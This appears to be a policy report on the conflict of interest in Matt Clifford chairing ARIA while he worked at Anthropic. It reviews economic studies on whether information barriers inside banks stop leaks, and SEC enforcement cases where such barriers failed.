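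The fourth condition barred Clifford from using the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile, or appearing to do so. Anyone could check his speeches and social media posts, but private meetings were harder to check. His job at Anthropic was to meet government officials, many of whom would have known that he chaired a British public agency, whether or not he mentioned it. The officials' notes might record what he said, but ARIA would have no right to see them.

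Under the fifth, he had to consider whether any of Anthropic's public positions might seem to conflict with his duties as interim chair, and to raise any concerns early. The positions were public, but Clifford alone had to judge whether they conflicted. On 9 September, for example, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Clifford could reasonably have thought this had nothing to do with ARIA, which funds research and does not test models for the government. Someone else might have thought it awkward for the chair of a public agency to represent a company that had just refused such a test. If Clifford had considered this and decided not to raise it, he would have left no record of the decision.

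Finally, ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of the safeguards and any problems, which meant about four reports before Clifford left. The reports could show how often he recused himself, but they could show a missed recusal only if someone at ARIA had noticed it. The people best placed to notice were in an awkward position, because Clifford chaired the board that oversees ARIA's executives.

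None of the conditions placed a duty on Anthropic. The company didn't have to log Clifford's contacts with ARIA, bar him from meetings about British start-ups or tell the department if he shared something he shouldn't have. A bank's compliance staff see both sides of a barrier, but the department could see only ARIA's side, through ARIA's own reports, and not Anthropic's, where the effects of a leak would appear.

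### When is a conflict too great for recusal?

Onwurah's House of Commons letter asked four questions about ARIA:

1. How had the government ensured that there were enough safeguards for people to have confidence in ARIA's independence?
2. What assessment of the conflict had it made before agreeing that Clifford could keep the chair?
3. What would prevent the sharing, "intentional or otherwise", of commercially valuable information from ARIA?
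4. Were there any circumstances in which the government would decide that a conflict was too great for recusal and that someone had to change roles?

McDonald answered the first question fairly fully for the interim period by listing the second set of safeguards, but he summarised the August set in only one sentence. On the second question, he said who had approved the safeguards and which code officials had followed, but he did not publish the assessment or explain why they had thought the conflict manageable. His answer to the third mostly stated what Clifford and ARIA ought to do. Telling a person to keep information confidential does little to prevent an accidental leak, which Onwurah had explicitly asked about.

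McDonald did not answer the fourth question. Officials had considered whether safeguards could reduce the conflict "sufficiently", which implies that in some cases they could not, but he gave no example of such a case and no test for identifying one. Clifford had resigned by then, so the government no longer had to decide the question in his case. It will need an answer the next time a lab hires someone who holds a public post.

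The OECD's test of whether a conflict is likely to recur would have counted against recusal in Clifford's case. Onwurah described much of the research ARIA funds as AI-related or AI-enabled, and Darling cited an investigation by the news site Democracy for Sale that found an eighth of ARIA's research funding over two years had gone to American technology firms and venture capital groups. A chair who withdrew from every decision that might affect a leading AI company would miss much of the agency's business, but if he took part in most of them, the recusal would protect very little. McDonald said the August safeguards were meant to let Clifford carry out his full responsibilities, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the recusal rule.

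A second committee chair, Liam Byrne, pressed the government to publish its reasoning. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked for the assessments, the advice, the safeguards and the criteria officials had used. He also asked whether the government would review its rules on movement between senior policy roles and large technology companies, and complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation directly. He wanted a reply by 11 September, but none appears to be public, though McDonald's letter to Onwurah addresses some of the same points.

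### After 6 November

Clifford's website now describes his time as ARIA's chair in the past tense. McDonald had said the department would start looking for a successor during the interim period, but the government does not appear to have named one. At the start of December, ARIA's *Our team* page still listed no chair. It gave the number of non-executive directors as seven but named only six.

McDonald's letter did not commit the department to publishing ARIA's fortnightly reports. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether or how often Clifford recused himself. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the safeguards work, because they applied for only two months, while MPs and journalists were watching, to a chair who was about to leave.

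The promised review is also narrower than the one Byrne requested. McDonald asked officials to consider how his newly formed department could better manage conflicts of interest, and to keep working with the Cabinet Office and other public bodies. He did not promise new rules on moves between government and technology companies, or say when the review would finish.

Such rules could affect other people at ARIA. Max Jaderberg, one of the six remaining directors, is president of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Sir Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, is one of ARIA's advisers. Neither has as direct a conflict as Clifford had, because Isomorphic does not sell general-purpose models and Hassabis has no seat on ARIA's board. But Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic, and ARIA's decisions on AI research could affect both companies. ARIA's published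 register of interests listed its programme directors' outside jobs, consultancies and grants (ARIA, 2023). Such a register shows that a tie exists but not which discussions a person left because of it.

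## Do barriers inside banks stop information from leaking?

Nobody outside ARIA and Anthropic could tell whether Clifford leaked anything, because a remark leaves no record. Leaks are easier to study at banks. Many thousands of bank employees work behind similar barriers, and bankers' secrets are most valuable to people who trade shares or publish forecasts, and both activities leave dated records. Economists have searched those records for signs of leaks for about two decades. Most of their studies found some, but two careful ones found little or nothing. None of this research measures biased advice.

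### Inferring a leak from its effects

Suppose a bank lends to a listed company, and the company's managers tell the loan officers about an upcoming sale of the business. A week before the announcement, the bank's traders buy the company's shares, and the price jumps when the news comes out. The loan officers may have tipped off the traders, but the traders may also have been lucky, or they may know the industry well because the bank does a lot of business in it.

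Since researchers can't listen to the conversations, they check whether the traders do unusually well when another part of the bank holds secrets. The usual tool is a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. In the invented example below, a bank's analyst and analysts at firms that don't lend all forecast a company's earnings per share, and the bank lends the company money partway through the period.

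| | Average forecast error before the loan | Average forecast error after the loan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's analyst | 12 cents | 8 cents | −4 cents |
| Analysts at firms that don't lend | 10 cents | 9 cents | −1 cent |

The bank's analyst improved by 4 cents, but some of that might have happened without the loan, for example because the company's business became steadier. The other analysts, who had no colleague with access to the loan file, improved by 1 cent. Subtracting their improvement from the bank analyst's leaves 3 cents, the estimated improvement due to the loan.

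The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the loan, both errors would have fallen by the same amount, so it doesn't matter that the bank's analyst started with the larger error. Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by showing that the two errors moved together before the loan. They can't prove it, because nobody can observe the forecasts the bank's analyst would have made without the loan.

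Something else might also have changed for the bank's analyst at the same time. For example, the bank might have given her an assistant when the company became an important client. Researchers can test for that by comparing her forecasts for the borrower with her forecasts for companies that didn't borrow. If the assistant made her better at everything, both sets of forecasts would improve.

Finally, forecasts and trades vary a lot by chance, so researchers need many loans to detect a 3-cent difference reliably. A study with too few loans has little power, meaning little ability to detect an effect of a given size, and can miss a real leak. If such a study finds "no evidence" of a leak, that is only weak evidence that none occurred.

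### Signs of leaks from lenders

Martin and Chen (2011), in *Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?*, made this comparison by matching syndicated loans, which several lenders fund together, with analysts' forecasts and companies' accounts. A bank's loan officers may see a borrower's revenue projections or acquisition plans well before the public does. Its analysts, on the other side of the barrier, are supposed to use only public information.

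After a bank made a loan, its analyst's forecasts for the borrower improved relative to those of other firms' analysts for the same company and to her own forecasts for companies that hadn't borrowed. Her error in forecasting annual earnings fell by about 17% of the average error in the sample. The gain was larger for small companies and for those on which analysts disagreed, where inside knowledge would help most. It came mainly from borrowers with bad news or weak credit, and from loans with financial covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a set limit. Lenders have to watch these borrowers' finances closely.

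The improvement appeared only when the analyst's bank was the lead arranger, the lender that organises the loan and deals most closely with the borrower. Analysts at banks that merely contributed money did no better than before. The gain is hard to explain by general talent, since it depended on the bank's role in a particular loan.

Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that a company's managers may speak more freely to an analyst whose employer has just arranged their loan. She would then learn more without anything crossing the barrier inside the bank. The concentration in bad news counts against this explanation, because managers have little reason to volunteer bad news to an analyst, while a loan agreement may require them to report it to the lender.

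Other researchers looked for leaks in share trading, where the profit motive is more direct. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023) summarises several of these studies. Massa and Rehman (2008) found that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from the funds' affiliated banks. Ivashina and Sun (2011) found that institutional investors that joined loan syndicates earned higher returns around major changes to the loans, which borrowers usually have to explain to their lenders. Massoud and colleagues (2011) found that hedge funds in a syndicate bet against the borrower's shares before the loan began or changed.

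These studies test different kinds of barrier. A bank and its affiliated mutual fund are separate businesses, so information has to pass from one to the other. But an investor that joins a syndicate is both lender and shareholder. At a small hedge fund, the same manager might read the borrower's confidential figures and decide whether to sell its shares, so Ivashina and Sun's result may reflect a missing barrier as much as a failed one.

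The results on share trading could also plausibly reflect skill rather than leaked information. A fund whose affiliated bank lends heavily to chemical companies may employ people who understand the chemical industry, and it might choose those shares well even if its managers never spoke to a loan officer.

### The objection from better data

Many studies of this kind rely on the quarterly reports in which American institutions list the shares they hold. These reports don't give the dates of trades. If a company announced a takeover in June, the report wouldn't show whether a fund bought its shares ten weeks before the news or two days before. It would also leave out any shares the fund bought and sold within the quarter.

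Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, instead used records of US trades at individual brokers from 1997 to 2002. They tested in several ways whether investment banks' clients profited from the banks' connections as takeover advisers, underwriters of new shares or lenders, and found little evidence that they did. According to Haselmann and colleagues, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu also examined the banks' own market making, in which a bank stands ready to buy and sell shares, and argued that their results cast doubt on the studies based on quarterly holdings.

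This is a serious challenge to Massa and Rehman and to Ivashina and Sun, but less so to Martin and Chen, who used forecasts rather than holdings. It is also mostly a test of whether banks tip off their clients, and a bank might refuse to do that but still let its own traders benefit from the information.

Griffin and colleagues concluded that institutions are "reluctant to use inside information in traceable manners". To avoid being traced, a client who received a tip could have traded through a broker with no connection to the deal. A comparison between connected and unconnected brokers would then have counted that trade in the unconnected group, even though it was based on a tip. The study is therefore good evidence that clients did not routinely trade on tips through the bank that supplied them, but weaker evidence that banks supplied no tips.

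### Trades by German banks

Haselmann and colleagues answered the objection about data by linking two sets of records that supervisors had never combined. BaFin, the German financial regulator, collected a record of every trade by institutions with a German banking licence, and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, kept a register of large loans. The linked data covered 47 banks and 618 listed companies from 2012 to 2017. The researchers examined about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, made around the time of 39,994 corporate events such as earnings reports and takeovers.

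Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a bank whose loan officers hold inside information about a borrower may trade the borrower's shares only if effective internal barriers keep that information from the traders. After the 2008 financial crisis, an expert group had proposed that the EU separate such trading from ordinary banking, but the EU chose to rely on barriers.

The researchers counted a bank as a company's main lender if it was the largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of the company's loans. They first compared each bank's trading on its own account in those companies' shares with its trading in other shares, and found that the borrowers' shares earned it between 4.5% and 6.1% more a year. Because expertise could have produced that gap, they then looked at the two weeks before each event. They compared the main lender's trading with that of other banks in the same share,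 and with its own trading in similar companies where it wasn't the main lender.

The difference was greatest before unscheduled events, such as profit warnings. Before unscheduled news that moved the share price by more than 2% relative to the market, main lenders bought more of the shares than other banks did if the news was good, and sold more if it was bad. Before unscheduled news that moved the price by less, their trading did not differ reliably from that of other banks. If expertise explained the difference, the pattern should be the opposite, because experts can foresee small, predictable news more easily than surprises.

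Before good surprises, main lenders bought an average of an extra 0.3 basis points of the company's shares, or about 300 shares in a company with ten million. This looks tiny partly because the average covers every bank and event, including the large majority in which the bank did not trade beforehand.

A bank that chose at random whether to buy or sell, once before the news and once after, would buy before a price rise and sell after it, or sell before a fall and buy after it, 25% of the time. Around the surprising events, banks with no main-lender relationship did this just under 26% of the time, and main lenders about 32%. The relationship was worth roughly €400,000 per company per quarter in extra trading profit, or about €800,000 in a comparison of the same bank and company at different times. The banks were main lender to eleven companies on average at any one time, so the lower figure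 comes to more than €4 million a quarter for each bank. Their trading in other shares roughly broke even or lost money.

#### Ruling out expertise

Haselmann and colleagues then looked for situations in which expertise and leaks would lead to different results. A bank that understands a company should still understand it in the months after the loan ends. But they found the advantage only while the bank was the main lender, with no reliable sign of it before or after.

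The timing of the effect was also consistent with a leak. German law requires banks to obtain financial information before they lend, and loan officers often meet the borrower's managers around that time. In the quarter after a new loan, the effect before good surprises was about three times as large as in other quarters for the same bank and company.

One test used events that involved two companies, such as a merger. Suppose a bank lends to company A but not to company B, and A is about to buy B. The bank's loan officers may know about the plan because A needs money for the purchase. In these cases, the bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade B's shares in the profitable order. The same bank had no advantage around B's other news, though it would have had one if its traders were simply good at judging B.

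After these tests, expertise seems unlikely to explain the whole result. But the researchers acknowledge that they never observed a loan officer telling a trader anything. They inferred the leak by ruling out other explanations.

#### How the information might cross

A loan officer could tell a trader directly. Haselmann and colleagues also point to a route through the barrier's own design. German banking rules require a central risk department that knows about all the bank's loans and trades, so it sees both sides of the barrier, as compliance staff do.

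Suppose a bank's trader has bet that a company's shares will fall, and the bank's loan officers learn that a rival is about to make a generous offer for the company. The risk department can see that the bank is about to lose money on the bet. It isn't allowed to tell the trader about the offer, but it can lower the amount he may risk on the shares. If his limit drops for no obvious reason, he can infer that someone at the bank knows something about the company, even though no one broke the rule against sharing secrets.

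The trades fit this account. Before good surprises, main lenders that had bet against the company closed or reduced the bet, and before bad surprises, those that owned the shares sold. But direct tips would produce the same pattern, so the trades can't show which route the information took. A natural next step would be to examine the limits that risk departments set, but the researchers had no records of them.

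Moving traders into a separate company seems to have done little to reduce leaks. A German law passed in 2013 required banks with very large trading businesses to put some of that trading into a legally separate subsidiary by July 2016, but left risk management centralised. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of leaks before and after the law. The comparison is limited because the data end in 2017 and the law had high thresholds and several exemptions.

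#### Accident or intent

Some of the trading looked deliberate, whereas a leak through risk limits could be an accident. Main lenders built their profitable positions from many small trades more often than other banks did, and the same bank changed how it traded a given share when it became the main lender. Small trades attract less attention from supervisors. The researchers acknowledge that they also move the price less, which would appeal to any trader who expected to make money.

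The advantage disappeared when the news moved the share price by more than 10%. Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions that BaFin described in its annual reports from 2012 to 2017 involved moves of that size, so Haselmann and colleagues suggest that banks avoided trades that a supervisor would notice. But the barrier may instead have worked properly in these cases, because the most important secrets are the ones most likely to put a company on the bank's restricted list. The trading data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

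Other traders seemed to suspect that main lenders had inside information about their borrowers. In private deals, where each party knows who the other is, main lenders got worse prices on their borrowers' shares than other banks did at almost the same moment. The difference was about 22% of the normal gap between buying and selling prices. Main lenders could avoid this penalty on an exchange, where traders are anonymous, and they were more likely to buy there before news about a borrower that was much better than expected.

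### A barrier that seems to hold

The strongest evidence in favour of barriers comes from currency trading. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) studies nearly every trade in the Israeli shekel from January 2019 to March 2024, about 20 million trades. Large banking groups often own both a dealer, which trades currencies with clients, and investment funds. The dealer learns valuable information from its clients' orders, and the funds could profit from it. American regulators therefore require a barrier between the two, and can punish a firm for a weak barrier even without evidence that anyone misused information. Barriers typically include separate entrances, soundproof walls and recorded communications.

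The researchers looked for days when a dealer made an exceptionally large trade, on the theory that a dealer trades most heavily when it has learned something important. They then compared the sister fund's trading that day with that of funds unconnected to the dealer. If the dealer had passed on its information, the sister fund should have traded more than usual, but it did not. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, starting from large trades by funds, and again found no response from the sister dealers.

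That result alone might only mean that the test was too weak, so Lee and colleagues tried the same method in two settings where they expected to find sharing. Dealers are known to share information with clients who trade with them often. When a dealer made a large trade, these clients increased their daily trading by 0.76 standard deviations, a measure of how much a fund's trading normally varies from day to day. The researchers excluded clients that traded with the dealer on or after the day of the large trade, so the increase was not just the other side of that trade.

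They also looked at funds within one banking group, which have no barrier between them. When one fund made a large trade, its sister funds increased their trading by 1.80 standard deviations, even when the funds used different dealers. This suggests what members of a group do when no barrier stops them. But sister funds may share managers or an investment strategy, so they could trade together without anyone passing on a secret. The researchers reply that shared managers or strategies would probably have made some sister funds trade before the event day, and they saw no build-up in trading before then.

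The null result in the December 2024 draft rules out an increase of more than 0.53 standard deviations in the sister funds' trading, about 70% of the response from regular clients, but not a smaller one. The reversed test was more precise, ruling out any response above 0.082 standard deviations, compared with 0.182 for regular trading partners. Both tests would have detected a total collapse of the barrier, but they might have missed occasional leaks.

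The measure also misses some uses of information. A fund that learns from its dealer that the shekel is about to fall might cancel a purchase or sell the amount it had meant to buy, and neither would raise its total trading. The measure would also miss a fund that waited a week to trade, although the researchers argue that currency information loses its value within days.

The dealers did not measurably share information with the sister funds behind the barrier, but they did share it with outside clients they traded with regularly. Information still left the firm, even though the barrier blocked the route regulators had targeted.

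### Why the studies disagree

Lee and colleagues list eight earlier studies that found breaches of barriers and one, by Griffin and colleagues, that didn't. They think tougher regulation after the 2008 crisis may explain why their own result differs. None of the nine studies used data from after 2013. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the German result, since its data cover 2012 to 2017, when American reforms were still taking effect.

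Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Griffin and colleagues found little evidence of leaks in American data that ended in 2002, years before those reforms. The German banks were also mainly subject to German and European rules, so a change in American law would matter most to those that also did business in the United States.

The value of the information may matter more. A loan officer may know about a takeover or a profit warning weeks ahead, and the unscheduled surprises in the German study moved share prices by an average of 6.5%. A currency dealer's knowledge of a client's order is valuable for a few days at most. Bankers should therefore be more tempted to pass on news of a takeover than of a client's order, and researchers should be more likely to notice the effects.

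Whether two units need to work together may also matter. Dealers and their sister funds can do their jobs without contact, and in the shekel market they virtually never traded with each other. A bank's lending and trading desks, however, put the same capital at risk, so somebody has to add up the bank's exposure to each company and act on the total. A trading desk also earns money for the bank itself, while most of a fund's gains go to its investors.

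Regulators also differed in how they punished failure. An American regulator can fine a firm for an inadequate barrier. If the German supervisor mainly pursued trades made before very large price moves, as its published cases suggest, a bank had less to fear from frequent trades before smaller moves.

No study changed one of these factors while holding the others constant, so how much each contributes is unknown. Together, the studies suggest that a barrier works best where the two sides have little need to deal with each other and a regulator inspects the barrier itself. It works worst where the information is valuable and the firm can't operate without someone who sees both sides.

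The studies also differ in what they can show. The German researchers had no banks without barriers to compare, so they could show that information still got through but not how much the barriers stopped. A barrier that stopped most leaks could still fail their test, which detects those that remain. Lee and colleagues did have a comparison, sister funds with no barrier between them.

### Tuch's case for testing barriers statistically

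If barriers leak in some settings, the law may be giving banks too much credit for having them. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, makes this argument in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers* (2014). As an agent, a large bank must tell each client any important information it has, but it must also keep its other clients' secrets. Suppose a bank advises a family on selling its company in exchange for shares in the buyer, and another department knows that the buyer, also a client, is close to bankruptcy. The bank owes the family a warning but can't give one without betraying the buyer.

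A barrier gives the bank a legal defence, so it can keep both clients. Tuch points out that banks still have this defence even though research has shown barriers failing in important settings. Other legal scholars had proposed removing the defence, but Tuch preferred to identify the failing barriers and penalise the banks responsible.

He blames the failures partly on weak market pressure. A client whose secrets leak has a reason to complain, but much of the harm falls on strangers who sold their shares to a better-informed bank, and the client has no reason to act for them. Some clients hire a bank for a merger once in a decade and don't know what to look for.

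Regulators also have trouble catching leaks, because leaks seldom leave a trace. The American lawyer Martin Lipton called the difficulty of discovering misuse "the greatest shortcoming of the Chinese Wall approach". Even when a regulator finds a suspicious trade, the bank can reply that its traders were clever or lucky, and a single trade seldom proves otherwise.

Tuch's solution is to look at many trades at once. A regulator would calculate the bank's return from trading shares while some part of the bank held confidential information about the company, and compare it with three other returns over the same period, after adjusting for movements in the whole market:

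- the bank's return on the rest of its portfolio, which would be high if its traders were simply skilled;
- the return that similar firms earned on the same shares, which would be high if those shares were easy to profit from;
- the bank's return on the same shares at times when it held no secrets, which would be high if it had a special feel for those companies.

If the bank made money when it held secrets, while all three benchmarks were close to zero, it would be reasonable to conclude that its barrier had failed. Tuch would make banks publish the four figures so that clients could react, and let regulators fine any bank that couldn't offer a convincing alternative explanation. Courts already accept this type of statistical evidence in cases of systematic discrimination by employers, where direct proof is also rare.

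The German study came close to trying this out. Haselmann and colleagues compared main lenders' trading in their borrowers' shares with the same banks' trading in other shares, with other banks' trading in the same shares, and with the main lenders' own trading in those shares outside the lending relationship. All three comparisons pointed towards leaks. The supervisors already held the necessary records, so the cost of a first attempt would have been modest. The researchers published results for the 47 banks together, so a regulator would still have to calculate the figures for each bank.

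Tuch recognises several weaknesses in the method. It needs repeated transactions, so it can't show whether a barrier failed in a particular deal. It applies only where a regulator knows that the bank held confidential information. Experts hired by the two sides might argue endlessly over the statistics, and banks might try to manipulate the figures. The German results suggest that one way they might do it is by confining informed trades to events too small to attract attention. A measure of total profit would be harder to evade than a search for large suspicious trades, because it would include the gains from many small ones.

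Tuch also expected the Volcker Rule to help. This American rule, part of the reforms after the 2008 crisis, bans banks with insured deposits from most trading on their own account, which removes much of the reason to pass secrets to a trading desk. It is a form of structural separation, but he feared that vague definitions and broad exemptions would weaken it.

### From the average bank to one person

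The German data illustrate Tuch's limitation about single deals. Banks traded in the profitable order around big surprises about 26% of the time without the lending relationship and about 32% of the time with it. An investigator would need roughly 400 events to have an 80% chance of telling those rates apart at the usual 5% significance threshold. The average company had about six unscheduled events in six years, so a bank that was main lender to eleven such companies would see about 70, and would trade before only some of them.

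An investigator could use this measure to assess the largest banks or the industry as a whole, but would struggle with an average bank and could learn almost nothing about one trader. Profits may be a more sensitive measure than direction. Even so, a trader who received one tip in a career could make a fortune from it without changing any average enough for a researcher to notice, and an honest trader could have a suspiciously good year.

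The averages are still informative about barriers in general. From them alone, a regulator in 2015 would have had good reason to doubt that a German bank's barrier kept every lending secret from its traders. A regulator in 2023 would have had good reason to be more confident in the barrier between a currency dealer and its sister fund. But neither could have used the averages to tell whether a particular loan officer or dealer had leaked information.

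Maya's case is harder still, because there would be only one event to study and nothing to average. She would sit on one panel, and her lab might bring forward one release after she learned the government's date. The lab could have many other reasons to hurry, and there would be no equally expert person off the panel whose lab could serve as a comparison.

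## How have barriers failed in enforcement cases?

An investigator can learn more from a single case than a statistician can, because she can demand emails, phone logs and compliance records and work out what one person knew and when. The SEC publishes its findings when it penalises a firm, and several of its recent cases involve people who, like Maya, held two roles at once.

### What inspectors found in 2012

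The SEC's 2012 staff report drew on inspections of nineteen brokers, including six of the largest (Pinedo 2012, *Good Walls, Better Compliance*). Formal procedures had improved since the staff's previous review in 1990. The staff credited firms with more formal training and better records of wall-crossings (reprinted in SIFMA 2020, *Protecting Firm and Client Information MNPI and Client Confidentiality*).

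The weak points lay outside those procedures, where inspectors found "a significant amount of informal, undocumented interaction" between staff who held secrets and the sales and trading staff who could profit from them. A crossing log lists only the people who asked for permission, so a firm with a perfect log could still know little about who had talked to whom.

Some firms placed few if any restrictions or checks on senior executives who could see one unit's secrets while running another unit that might profit from them.

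Some firms also had no controls for employees who learned secrets outside investment banking, for example by sitting on a company's board or a bankruptcy committee. They had built barriers around the departments they expected to receive secrets, but an employee who learns secrets as a director may work on the trading side.

The inspectors praised firms that had extended their reviews beyond shares to instruments such as credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Someone with confidential information about a company can use such instruments to profit without trading its shares.

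### Three causes of failure

SEC cases since 2020 show the same gaps at particular firms. Some firms had no effective barrier for the person concerned, and others had a barrier on paper that nobody checked. In two cases, employees admitted breaking, or allegedly broke, rules they knew.

| Case | What went wrong | Penalty or outcome | Did the SEC find that someone used a secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
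| Ares Management, 2020 | No barrier for a company director who also took part in trading decisions | $1 million | No |
| MIO Partners, 2021 | Inadequate controls on consultants who also oversaw investments | $18 million | No |
| Marathon Asset Management, 2024 | No vetting of an outside adviser who held secrets | $1.5 million | No |
| Silver Point Capital, 2024 | No effective control on a consultant's contact with traders, the SEC alleged | SEC dropped the case in 2025 | No, it alleged only a risk |
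| Morgan Stanley, 2024: trading division | Barrier not enforced | Part of a settlement of more than $249 million | No |
| Virtu Americas, 2025 | Traders could reach client data with shared passwords, the SEC alleged | $2.5 million | No |
| Morgan Stanley, 2024: tips to investors | Deliberate breach | Part of the same settlement | Yes |
| Rakesh Ahuja, 2026 | Deliberate breach, the SEC alleged | About $143,000 | Alleged; he settled without admitting it |

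### No barrier for the person concerned

In 2016 Ares, a Los Angeles investment firm, invested several hundred million dollars of its clients' money in a listed company, which entitled Ares to appoint two of the company's directors. One was a senior member of the team that made the deal, and he continued to take part in Ares's decisions about buying more of the company's shares.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Ares Management LLC* (2020) lists what he and his team learned from the company that year: possible changes in senior management, adjustments to its hedging, an attempt to sell an asset, and interest in issuing shares to pay off a debt that worried the market. During the same period Ares bought more than a million of the company's shares, about 17% of those available to the public.

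Ares had put the company on its restricted list, which blocked every order until compliance staff approved it. Before approving an order, the staff had to ask the Ares director whether he held material non-public information and confirm that the company's trading window was open, meaning that the company's own directors and employees were free to trade.

They always confirmed that the trading window was open, but that didn't show what this director knew. The company's chief executive opened the window for all employees and directors at once, and company policy still forbade trading by anyone who knew something material.

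Asking the director should have filled the gap, but in many instances the records did not show whether anyone had asked. When compliance staff did ask, they let him and his team judge whether their own information was material. The procedures also did not require staff to find out whom he had told, although he regularly shared board information with his team, as the firm's agreement with the company allowed. The British government relied on a similar self-assessment when it left Clifford to recognise which of ARIA's decisions might favour Anthropic.

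Debevoise's *SEC to Fund Managers with Access to MNPI* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, recommended asking systematic questions before risky trades and keeping careful records of the answers. Ares enlarged its compliance teams, standardised its checks and improved its training. Good questions could work in a firm like Ares because compliance staff can refuse to approve a trade once they learn that someone involved has inside information. But the questions depend on an honest answer from the person with the most to gain, and keeping the director out of the trading decisions would have been simpler.

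McKinsey, which has also advised the American drug regulator, had a similar problem on a larger scale. Its subsidiary MIO Partners, which invests money for current and former McKinsey partners and employees, had hundreds of millions of dollars in companies that McKinsey was advising. Some of the partners who oversaw MIO's investment choices also learned of planned bankruptcies and mergers, and of unpublished financial results, through their consulting work, according to the SEC's *McKinsey Affiliate to Pay $18 Million for Compliance Failures* (2021).

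The SEC was mainly concerned that client secrets might reach McKinsey's investment arm, MIO. But in one example, a McKinsey partner had access to confidential information about a stake that MIO held, through an outside fund manager, in a company reorganising in bankruptcy. The SEC saw a risk that a McKinsey unit could influence the reorganisation plan to favour MIO's stake.

That is a risk of biased advice, which barrier cases seldom address. A barrier can sometimes reduce such bias. If the consultants had not known what MIO owned, they could not have tilted their advice to suit those holdings. But a barrier cannot reduce bias this way when an adviser's interest is her own job, because she knows who employs her.

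#### Creditors' committees

When a company struggles to pay its debts, its largest lenders often form a committee to negotiate with it. The committee hires advisers, who may see the company's confidential accounts. Members who want to see them too sign a non-disclosure agreement and stop trading the company's debt, so those who prefer to keep trading put off signing.

In 2020, analysts at Marathon, a New York investment firm that specialises in distressed debt, joined a committee of lenders to a foreign company hurt by the pandemic. In October the committee's financial adviser signed a non-disclosure agreement and began receiving the company's confidential information. Marathon did not sign one until 5 November. Before then, its analysts had many calls with the adviser and discussed strategy with the Marathon trader who was buying the company's bonds.

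Marathon built up bonds with a face value of about €35 million between March and August. From September to 5 November it added €94 million, and from October it also sold more than €22 million of credit default swaps, a position that loses money if the company defaults. The SEC's *In the Matter of Marathon Asset Management, L.P* (2024) does not find that confidential information prompted any of these trades. Marathon may have bought the distressed bonds simply because they looked cheap.

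Marathon's protection depended on the adviser, who knew the secrets and was guiding members who were not supposed to know them. According to the written record, the adviser withheld some documents marked as containing private information until Marathon signed, having already sent them to members who signed earlier. But nobody could show that the adviser had separated its calls in the same way, and Marathon had neither checked how the adviser handled secrets nor asked for a written assurance. The SEC penalised Marathon for having no procedure requiring either step.

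Silver Point, another investor in distressed debt, fought a similar charge. Its consultant, a lawyer, sat on a committee of creditors negotiating over Puerto Rico's defaulted bonds. According to the SEC's *Silver Point Capital, L.P* (2024), he received secrets from a confidential mediation between September 2019 and February 2020. The SEC alleged that during those months he had extensive contact with Silver Point's trading desk, without involving compliance, while the firm kept buying the bonds. It alleged that this arrangement created a substantial risk of misuse, but not that he had passed on any secrets.

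According to Bond Case Briefs' *SEC Moves to Dismiss Case Against Hedge Fund Silver Point Capital* (2025), the firm replied that a four-year investigation and a review of roughly 350,000 documents had produced no evidence that he shared inside information. That is fairly good evidence that he did not send tips in writing, but much weaker evidence about what he said on the telephone, since by then nobody could ask him.

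The SEC dropped its case against Silver Point in spring 2025, little more than three months after filing it, citing only the case's "specific facts and circumstances." Seward & Kissel, a law firm, pointed out that the SEC had sued in the last weeks before a change of administration and would have faced substantial risks at trial. The dismissal therefore does not establish that Silver Point's controls were adequate, but it leaves the charge unproven, so the case can only illustrate how a barrier might fail.

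### A barrier that nobody checked

Morgan Stanley had the controls expected of an information barrier, including a watch list, annual staff training, and mandatory formal wall-crossings. Its syndicate desk, on the private side of the barrier, handled block trades. In a block trade, a large shareholder sells millions of shares at once to a bank, which resells them to investors. News of a coming block can push the share price down, so sellers usually demand secrecy.

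Before bidding, the desk needed to know what the shares would sell for, and traders on the public side had the best idea. The bank's policy was to bring a trader over the wall before discussing any block that might involve material non-public information. The desk did this for blocks sold through a registered public offering, but typically not for unregistered blocks, which are sold under an exemption from registration. The traders it consulted about unregistered blocks could then keep trading the shares, and the bank did not have to put the company on its watch list, though it often did.

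The trading division sold some of these shares short while the desk was still negotiating. A short seller sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls before she buys them back. In February 2021 the short selling set off an automatic alert. Part of the division had built up a short position on the 16th and 17th, and the block changed hands overnight, after the market closed on the 17th.

The bank reviewed the alert almost a year later. The reviewer reasoned that nobody could have traded on inside knowledge of the sale during market hours, because the sale happened outside them. But the desk had been negotiating the sale on both days. The monitoring system had raised a well-founded alert, and the reviewer dismissed it because they misjudged when the inside information arose.

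The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2024) records a failure to enforce the barrier but no finding that the traders used the confidential information. Because the bank had skipped the procedure for bringing traders across the barrier, it could not properly examine whether they had used it. Weak records can thus protect a firm from the more serious charge of misuse, since the documents that might prove it were never created.

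Virtu Americas, a trading firm, carried out orders for large investors and also traded for its own profit. Large investors often spread an order over several days, so a trader who sees the first day's purchases can buy ahead of the rest. Virtu told the public that it used "systemic separation" to keep its business groups apart. The SEC alleged that Virtu's own traders could open the database of client trades with two widely shared generic logins, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for Q4 2025*.

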